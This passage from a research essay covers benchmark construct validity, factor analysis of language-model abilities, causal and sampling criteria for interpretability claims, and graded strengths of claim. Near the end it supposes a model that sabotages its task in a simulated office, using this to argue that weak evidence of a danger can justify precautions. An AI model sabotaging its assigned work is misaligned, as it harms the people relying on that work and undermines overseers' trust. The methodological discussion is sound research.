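3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. If the questions come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty when comparing models.
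7. Examine the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but call for more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

The percentages describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never discuss validity. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them examined (a kappa of 0.524), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Even so, the 35.2% is a serious problem for claims about general abilities, because nobody can check convergence or divergence with a single test.

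### Three accounts of validity

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what this evidence is supposed to establish. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts.

On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. The Olympiad score therefore measures reasoning only if the model has some property of reasoning that produced the score. The best argument for this account is that it matches how most people understand measurement. A thermometer is no use if its reading depends on something other than temperature, even if that reading correlates well with those of other instruments.

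Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Interpretability research might one day settle this, but so far it has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Identifying the ability with the behaviour itself would lose the causal claim that set the account apart, because success on logic puzzles doesn't cause success on Olympiad problems.

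The argument-based account, which Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed, treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make a strong case for it. They write an inference as

measurement and assumptions → conclusion

and ask researchers to state every assumption, collect evidence for and against it, and narrow the conclusion accordingly. To get from the Olympiad score to reasoning, one has to assume that the model would do as well on new Olympiad problems, that it would do as well on other tests of reasoning, and that those tests together capture what reasoning is. Each assumption can fail separately.

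Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show what is missed when a benchmark is simply judged valid or invalid. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is poor evidence of how accurately a model classifies images in general, but much better evidence of which model classifies them best.

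Freiesleben objects that Kane's account explains a lot about how to use a score but little about what reasoning is. It also makes validity very broad, because a test's validity then depends partly on the ethical consequences of using it. Kane himself accepted that abstract constructs usually need a theory of how they relate to other things.

The third account, from Cronbach and Meehl, supplies that theory. It defines a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of lawlike relations among constructs and measurements. Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has specific tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. A benchmark designer would specify these relations first, write and validate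 tests for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and then check for the expected correlations across many models.

Freiesleben prefers this account because it says what a construct means without requiring a hidden attribute. It is also easier to apply to models than to people, since a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired. Borsboom replies that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real cause should produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary step. Even if there is no such cause, the correlations give some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology.

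If the expected correlations don't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because either the tests or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, but someone who always blames the tests can never discover that the theory is wrong.

The accounts are largely compatible, and Freiesleben and Zezulka add a theory of the construct to their own conditions when the claim is about a latent ability. The network is the most practical guide to collecting evidence today. But only the causal account requires an ability to exist inside the model, so if "the model can reason" means only that its scores fit a network, the claim is weaker than most readers will think.

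### A factor model with four tests

Researchers study convergence and divergence with factor models, which explain correlations among tests by a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. With one factor, a model's score on test *i* is

xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ

Here *f* is the model's level on the factor, the loading λᵢ is how strongly test *i* depends on the factor, and *eᵢ* is whatever is specific to that test, including chance. If the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

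Imagine two groups of language models that take the same four tests, with these correlations:

| Pair of tests | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad and logic | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| History and geography | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Olympiad and history | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Olympiad and geography | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Logic and history | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Logic and geography | 0.48 | 0.20 |

One factor fits group A perfectly, with loadings of 0.9 for the Olympiad, 0.8 for logic, 0.7 for history and 0.6 for geography. The squared loadings average 0.575, so the factor accounts for 57.5% of the variance in scores.

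A single factor cannot explain the correlations in group B. If it could, the Olympiad-logic correlation times the history-geography correlation would equal the Olympiad-history correlation times the logic-geography correlation, because each would be the product of all four loadings. In group A both products are 0.30, but in group B they are 0.64 and 0.04. Explaining group B requires one factor for Olympiad and logic and another for history and geography, with a correlation of 0.25 between the two. The scores in group B would therefore support a claim that reasoning is distinct from knowledge, while those in group A would not.

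### General factors among language models

Real language models have mostly looked like group A. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because that should also appear on spatial tests, which their benchmarks lacked.

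The pattern may be changing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used principal component analysis, a related method that does not separately account for error in each test. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason in writing arrived. The drop would fit a growing difference between reasoning and recall, but the 92% figure comes from eight models and the 64% figure from four. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

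A general factor may also just reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. With an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and models' scores on that factor rose with their number of parameters.

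Kearns then fitted what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. It makes each ability depend partly on size:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

It also rescales the scores to reflect the S-shaped rise in accuracy from guessing towards 100%. Three factors replaced the dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest relates mainly to counting and simple parsing, the next to sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third to keeping track of changes over many steps.

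Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusory stand-in for model size, but the thesis's other results don't fully support this. An analysis that rescaled the scores without including size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect the amount of training data, which the analysis did not include.

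The new model also predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.156 against 1.473). It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many open models are modified versions of a few originals, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. The study is good evidence that the number of abilities researchers find depends on how they model the scores, but weaker evidence that there are three.

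### Why a shared factor need not be a shared mechanism

A factor describes differences between models. If every model in a sample reasoned equally well, reasoning would produce no differences in scores, so no factor would appear even though each model had the ability. Training on more text could also improve a model's arithmetic and its French through separate circuits. The two scores would then correlate strongly across models, even though no model used a common mechanism for both.

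In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose that models have many small, unrelated skills, so that having one says nothing about having another. Each test draws on a random selection of them: 81% for the Olympiad, 64% for logic, 49% for history and 36% for geography. If all the skills matter equally, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. For Olympiad and logic that is

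√(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72

The other pairs also match group A exactly. The same six correlations can therefore come from one general ability or from many unrelated skills, and we cannot determine which by analyzing those correlations.

Krakauer mentions another possibility, that abilities start out separate and help one another develop, so he distinguishes the general factor as a statistical summary from the general factor as a cause. Kearns likewise makes no causal claim, and suggests that researchers could look for causes by intervening on circuits. The experiment would be to disable a component of a single model and check whether the model gets worse at several kinds of reasoning at once but not at other tasks.

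### Whether human categories fit at all

The argument so far depends on the assumption that "reasoning" names something both people and models could have. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving models human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

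Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and its loadings may be quite different for language models. Before comparing the two, researchers need to establish measurement invariance. This means that people and models with the same level of the trait would have the same distribution of scores on each item:

P(score | trait level, group) = P(score | trait level)

On one personality questionnaire, a model can appear to have a fairly ordinary personality by agreeing with every statement. For each trait, the questionnaire balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverses the scoring of the opposites. A model that answers "strongly agree" to everything gets 5 on half the items and 1 on the rest, for an average of 3. Human averages on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66.

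Cognitive tests can mislead in the same way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave models and 11 people a spatial working memory test that involves searching boxes for tokens without reopening boxes known to be empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had their earlier moves in the prompt, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. A low score on this test therefore mainly reflects difficulty remembering in people, but difficulty using information they already have in models.

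Freiesleben would still start from human categories. People who read that a model can reason will take "reason" to mean what it means for a person, so a technical definition that departs from ordinary usage will mislead them. Researchers can revise the network later if models turn out to be organised differently.

Kearns would derive constructs from the models' own pattern of results. This largely answers the objection that human categories may not fit, because a factor found this way describes real differences between models, even if people don't differ in the same way. Sühr and colleagues also call for constructs specific to models. But the factors depend on the tests and models used. Kearns used only multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, and someone has to decide what sarcasm and causal judgement have in common. Calling that factor "reasoning" would bring back the human associations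 the method was supposed to avoid. Sühr and colleagues argue that if a test claims to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart, its results also have to fit the relations established for people. A factor that doesn't fit them can still be useful, but it needs a different name.

Researchers can also run experiments on models that they cannot run on people. They can give a model the same question again with the answers reordered, or give two models identical extra training on a task before testing them. If the higher-scoring model loses its lead after this training, the lead probably reflected preparation more than ability.

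## When a finding about one task family supports a general claim

How broad a conclusion a study supports depends on what its method can establish and how the researchers chose its prompts, tasks and models. Tools from causal inference can be used to assess the method, and tools from survey statistics to assess those choices. With both, researchers can estimate how much evidence a claim needs.

### The causal ladder

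Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Claims on higher rungs require stronger evidence. One of their examples is head 9.6, a name mover in the indirect-object circuit. Here *h* is the head's activity, *y* is the model's next word, and the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

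| Rung | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the head's activity predict the word that the model writes? | P(y, given h) |
| Intervention | If an experimenter sets the head's activity to another value h′, how do the model's answers change? | P(y, given do(h = h′)) |
| Counterfactual | The model wrote "Mary" after this sentence. Would it have done so if the head's activity had been h′ and everything else had stayed the same? | The value of y for this sentence, with h′ in place of h |

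The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed, as opposed to one that merely occurred.

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. For example, patching can show that the head affects the output on the tested sentences, but not that the head is necessary, because the backup name movers may be able to replace it. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse patching in both directions. Putting the head's normal activity into a run on an altered sentence tests whether the head is enough to restore the answer. The reverse, putting altered activity into a normal run, tests whether the answer depends on the head.

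Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual evidence exceptionally hard to obtain, because the researcher has to know what to hold fixed. This is true in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But an experimenter can run a language model on the same sentence twice and change only one attention head, so patching seems to answer the counterfactual question for a single component. Concepts are harder, because finding out what the model would have written if it had not represented Mary as the recipient requires knowing which activity represents that. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

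### Explanations that fit the same evidence

An equivalence class, in this context, is a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose that a probe separates true from false sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France". At least three explanations fit:

- The model represents whether the sentence is true.
- The model represents whether the city and the country belong together.
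- The activity carries information about truth, but the model does not use it.

Another thousand sentences of the same form would not help, because all three explanations predict the same scores on them. Negated sentences would show whether the probe detects truth or only whether a sentence's terms belong together, and they revealed this confusion in the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues trained. Intervening on the probe's direction would test whether the model uses the information. The best new tasks are therefore those for which the remaining explanations predict different results, even if other tasks look more different from the original.

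How far a researcher must narrow the class depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, classification needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two groups. Steering needs the set of dimensions that carries the concept, and editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual elements within that set. A probe can therefore be good enough for a lie detector without showing how the model represents truth.

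### Carrying an effect over to new prompts

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how often each type of prompt occurs:

effect in the new setting = Σ (effect for a type × share of that type in the new setting)

Suppose that patching a head changes a model's score by 3 when the indirect object comes first and by 1 when it comes second. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 2. On a new dataset in which the indirect object comes second 90% of the time, weighting the two effects by their new frequencies gives a predicted average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Using only the original average would give the wrong prediction of 2, which is a good reason to report effects by type.

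The formula works only if the effect for each type is the same in both settings and every type in the new setting also occurs in the old one. Nainani and colleagues' test of the indirect-object circuit did not meet the second condition, because it used sentences that repeat both names and the original data had none. There was therefore no measured effect for those sentences to put into the formula.

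Joshi and colleagues suggest that such conditions might let researchers predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to. They pose this as a research question and note that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the theory. Its immediate use is more modest. Researchers who apply it have to list how the new prompts differ from the old ones and say which of those differences should not matter.

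### How many templates are enough

Suppose that researchers draw *T* templates at random from a large population and find the same mechanism in every one. If a share *q* of the population lacks the mechanism, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ᵀ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound on the share that lacks it:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

| Templates, all with the mechanism | Share of templates that may lack it |
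|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 15 | Up to 18% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates for indirect objects. Even if they had drawn the templates at random and found the mechanism in each, up to 18% of all templates could lack it. The 100,000 sentences they made from those templates do not affect this bound. If one of the 15 templates lacks the mechanism, the bound rises to 28%.

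A similar calculation applies to accuracy. Let s_T be the standard deviation of accuracy between templates, and s_I² the variance between items (filled-in prompts) within a template. With *T* templates and *n* items for each,

squared error = s_T²/T + s_I²/(Tn)

Suppose that s_T is 0.15 and s_I² is 0.25, the value for a model that gets half the items right. A researcher can allocate 1,000 items in several ways.

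| Design | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 template with 1,000 items | 0.15 |
| 10 templates with 100 items each | 0.05 |
| 100 templates with 10 items each | 0.02 |

A calculation that ignored the templates would give an error of 0.016 for all three designs. With one template, the real error is 0.15, nearly ten times larger. Adding items to that template would widen the gap, because the calculated error would shrink while the real one stayed the same.

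The formula comes from survey sampling, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a fuller version of it on language models. One dataset was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. Differences between templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance. But each template is a different problem, not a rewording of the same one, so the result is better evidence about sampling tasks than about rephrasing.

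Grouping matters less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects that Qiu also analysed. Differences between projects typically explained only 3.4% of the variance, and choosing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), four wordings of the prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance, while differences between questions explained most of it. All four wordings kept the same answer format, though, and Messing also cites a study in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy.

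It is therefore risky to assume either that wording matters or that it doesn't. A small pilot can settle this if it uses several templates, since a study with only one contains no information about s_T. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that published results from as few as three earlier systems could predict the typical loss of precision for a new one. Repeating the same question is usually a poor use of model calls. On MMLU, Messing found that asking every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls on new questions and then new wordings.

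### When the templates are not a random sample

Both calculations assume random sampling from a defined population, and researchers rarely sample templates this way. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how much wording affects scores, used GPT-4o to paraphrase existing prompts into 12 templates. If a mechanism appeared in all 12, the formula would give a bound of 22%, but only for the wordings that GPT-4o tends to produce. The five templates in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) are variants of one base prompt, with changes such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers" or "A)" for "A.". They suit a study of small formatting changes, but they are not independent draws from any wider population.

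The problem is more serious when a type of prompt had no chance of being selected. All of Wang and colleagues' templates repeat one name and mention the other once. A hundred more such templates would have lowered the calculated bound to 3% but provided no evidence about sentences that repeat both names. Qiu had the same problem with SWE-bench. Only three projects had at least 40 tasks, so a test that took 40 tasks from one project could not include the other nine, and reweighting the sample could not have corrected for their absence.

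Templates can also be less independent than they look. The GSM-Symbolic templates come in three levels of difficulty, but all derive from the same 100 questions. Qiu first separated pilot templates from test templates within each level, then noticed that most of the pilot questions were also in the test set at another level. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged, but the correction for another measure, whether the model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts, worked less well than it had seemed to.

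Researchers can get closer to a random sample by turning sentences from ordinary text into templates, or by listing the features that may vary and drawing combinations at random. If they have to write the templates themselves, they should report the results for each template and treat the bounds as optimistic.

### Criteria for four strengths of claim

The criteria below are a proposal, not an accepted standard, and nobody has tested whether findings that meet them hold up better than findings that don't. They follow Salaudeen and colleagues' principle that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Each row adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

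| Strength of claim | Typical wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "This model did X here" | One clear case; a control for the most obvious simpler explanation; the exact prompt, model version and date |
| Task | "It usually does X in this task" | A named population of prompts; templates drawn at random from it; the same causal test on each, with failures reported |
| Task family | "It does X in most tasks of this kind" | At least five held-out tasks, chosen before the search for the mechanism; the same test, unchanged; comparison tasks from outside the family |
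| General capacity | "It can plan" or "It can reason" | Several families that have little in common except the ability; tasks on which rival explanations predict different results; evidence that the tests measure the ability |

The requirement to name a population extends an item in Joshi and colleagues' checklist, under which authors write what a claim applies to "and not beyond". If a claim is only about behaviour, a behavioural test can replace the causal one.

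The idea of fixing the tasks in advance comes from *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations. The format includes a public plan, dated before the developers finish building the evaluation, that states the intended claims and the criteria for including or excluding tasks. Without such a plan, researchers can redefine the task family after seeing the results to exclude every failure. Mahale registered the analyses beforehand, as did Gringras and Salahshoor, so the practice is feasible in this field. Supporting the word "most" at 95% confidence takes at least five randomly drawn tasks, and five are enough only if the mechanism passes on all of them. The held-out tasks must also come from different sources than the original ones, for the reason Qiu discovered.

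Using the same test for every task matters because a researcher who can adjust the method for each task can probably find a version that works on it. Standardising only one part of the method is not enough. In Mahale's analysis, the choice of success measure contributed more than any other choice to the disagreement between circuits, yet standardising it would have lowered the share of conflicting statements only from 73% to 59%.

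The controls come mainly from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). It recommends running each method on a null baseline, such as a model with random weights or data with scrambled labels, and checking that the result disappears. Comparison tasks from outside the family show whether a circuit is specific to that family.

Each of the four claims can be about one model or many. Trott points out that the models available for study exist because of particular research and commercial interests, so they are not a random sample of possible models. The formula for templates therefore doesn't apply to them. Researchers can instead choose models that differ in developer, architecture and size, name them, and say in what respect the mechanism is the same in each. Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur are those that operate directly on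 the sequence of words and help to predict the next one, as induction heads do. A claim that another model shares a mechanism defined in human terms, such as one for honesty, deserves more initial doubt.

Gringras and Salahshoor's work on outdated models is a reason to report the date, which is easy to do. The date matters most for commercial models that their owners update or withdraw.

### An example, filled in

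A hypothetical study looks at how models keep track of who holds an object. Given "Ana has the key. Ana hands the key to Ben. The key is now with", the model should write "Ben". The researchers find six attention heads that seem to carry information about the current holder to the end of the passage.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim the researchers hope to make | Language models use a few heads to track changes described in a text |
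| Rung of the claim | Intervention |
| Population of prompts | English passages of up to 60 words, from a collection of 20,000 short stories, in which one object changes hands once |
| Sample | 59 passages drawn at random and turned into templates, each with 50 sets of names and objects |
| Held-out tasks | Ten drawn at random from a list of 400 everyday changes, such as a lamp going on or a guest moving to another room, before the search for heads began |
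| Causal test | Patch the heads' activity from a passage with a different final state. A template or task passes if the answer switches at least 80% of the time |
| Simpler explanation 1 | The heads copy the last name. Control: "Ana hands the key to Ben while Carl watches" |
| Simpler explanation 2 | Any six heads would have this effect. Control: random heads from the same layers |
| Comparison tasks | Five tasks that involve no change, such as naming capital cities. Ablating the heads hardly affects them |
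| Models and date | Open models A, B and C, from three developers, tested in October 2026 |
| Result | A and B: 59 of 59 templates and 7 of 10 held-out tasks, and both controls succeed. C: the search finds no heads that pass |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other heads may be able to do the same work. Model C may use a mechanism that the search cannot detect |
| Conclusion | In models A and B, a few heads retrieve the current holder of an object in short English passages, and the same heads retrieve the results of several other kinds of change |

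The result for the original task is strong. If the heads failed on more than 5% of such templates, 59 successes in a row would be unlikely. For the held-out tasks, seven successes out of ten are too few to show that the heads work on most of the 400 kinds of change. If they worked on only 39%, a random sample of ten would still include seven or more successes about 5% of the time. Claiming "most" would have required nine successes, so the conclusion uses "several" instead.

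The researchers also have to drop "language models" from their claim, since one of the three models showed no sign of the mechanism. The study doesn't support the claim that models A and B understand the stories, because that claim is about a general capacity and all the tasks belong to a single family.

### Would such criteria stifle exploration?

Exploratory studies often begin with one odd result on one prompt. If every paper had to include 59 random templates and ten held-out tasks, many useful papers would never appear, and researchers with little computing power would suffer most.

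However, the criteria apply to individual claims rather than whole papers. Someone who reports that a model did something once needs only the evidence in the top row of the table. Joshi and colleagues likewise write that their checklist is "not meant to discourage exploratory work", and argue that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one without support. Lan and colleagues think a free-form style suited interpretability when it was new, but that the field now has enough experience to begin setting standards, which should be minimal and open to revision.

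This reply works only if reviewers accept narrow claims, and there is some evidence that AI reviewers mark them down. So a conference that adopted the criteria would also have to tell its reviewers not to treat limited scope as a weakness.

Neel Nanda and colleagues propose a more radical alternative: researchers should pick measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge methods by their success on those tasks, whether or not the methods explain the model. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in is informative only if it depends on something that also matters for the goal. They cite probes that worked on their training data and failed when the data changed. Both views are partly right. A company doesn't need a theory of what a probe detects if it uses the probe on one kind of customer message and keeps testing it on fresh samples of those messages. If it relies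 on the probe in situations it hasn't sampled, it needs either such a theory or much more testing.

### Can any finite set of tests establish a capacity?

No number of successes proves that a mechanism is present in every template. The upper bound on the failure rate falls to 1% after 299 templates with no failures, but it never reaches zero. Successes can still support claims about "most" or "nearly all" cases, which is what people usually mean when they attribute an ability to someone, as when they call someone a good driver despite occasional mistakes.

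There is no list of all the tasks that require a general capacity such as reasoning, so nobody can draw a random sample of them, and the sampling formulas do not apply. Support for a claim that a model has such a capacity has to come from ruling out other explanations for its successes, such as memorised answers or a shortcut. Each success on a task where one of these explanations predicts failure rules out that explanation, although someone may later think of another.

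Like most scientific claims, a claim about a capacity remains provisional. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly consider validity an iterative process that no single checklist can complete. Stating which rival explanations the tests have eliminated helps readers judge the claim and improve on the tests.

### The cost of claiming too little

Strict standards prevent some false generalisations, but they also discourage people from stating true ones. If Wang and colleagues had presented their circuit as a fact about 15 templates, others would have had less reason to test it on sentences that repeat both names. Those tests showed that GPT-2 small reuses nearly all of the circuit on such sentences, which was worth knowing even though the explanation of the circuit failed there.

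Underclaiming does the most harm when the finding is a warning. Suppose a model sabotages its task in one simulated office. The evidence shows only that at least one such case exists, but it would be foolish to wait for tests in 59 randomly drawn offices before taking precautions. A precaution that would prevent a loss 20 times its expense is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds 1/20. Evidence too weak to justify a general claim can therefore still justify acting. Assurances of safety should be held to a stricter standard, because an unjustified one may lead people to drop precautions they need.

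Authors can avoid much of this problem by stating the finding and the broader conjecture separately and saying how confident they are in each. Olsson and colleagues did this when they rated their evidence on induction heads in large models as "medium". A conjecture is most useful when it comes with a prediction, such as which other tasks should involve the mechanism and which should not.

### Existing checklists

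Several groups have proposed rules for reporting or checking claims, and these overlap only in part.

| Proposal | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | The quantity measured; the rungs of the method and the claim; alternatives not ruled out; what the authors varied; where the claim applies |
| Lin and Liu | Whether the claim is causal; the strategy that supports it; numbered assumptions; a test or possible refutation of each core assumption; what follows if they fail |
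| *Evaluation Cards* | A dated plan with scope, claims and criteria for choosing tasks; a definition of the ability; limits on applying the result in other contexts |
| Lan and colleagues | Random or complete samples, with negative cases; held-out data; null baselines; causal tests |

The checklist by Joshi and colleagues addresses scope inflation most directly. One of its sample entries limits a claim to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and excludes larger models and other tasks. But the checklist sets no requirements for how authors choose their prompts or how many they need. It also classifies patching between two prompts as counterfactual evidence in one kind of study, while the scoring rules in the same paper classify it as interventional.

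Lin and Liu demonstrate their protocol on the indirect-object circuit. They would have the paper on that circuit state three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route by which the model identifies the indirect object, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. These are important, but none concerns new prompts, so a paper could satisfy the whole protocol with a single template.

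Lan and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens after a paper is published. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. This would make scope inflation easier to spot, because a reader could trace a statement about "language models" back to the templates and models that researchers tested. Lan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the platform would be much less useful without active participation.

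Joshi and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. MIAME is a minimum set of details that biologists report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Joshi and colleagues' checklist resembles MIAME because it mainly lists things for authors to disclose, whereas the four strengths of claim proposed here are closer to GRADE.

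Lin and Liu expect some authors to respond to a checklist with boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish it from substantive assumptions and tests. For claims about scope, the difference is usually easy to see. "Our results may not generalise to other tasks" is true of every study and contains nothing a reader can check. If a paper reports instead that "the heads failed on three of the ten held-out tasks", the next researcher knows where to start.
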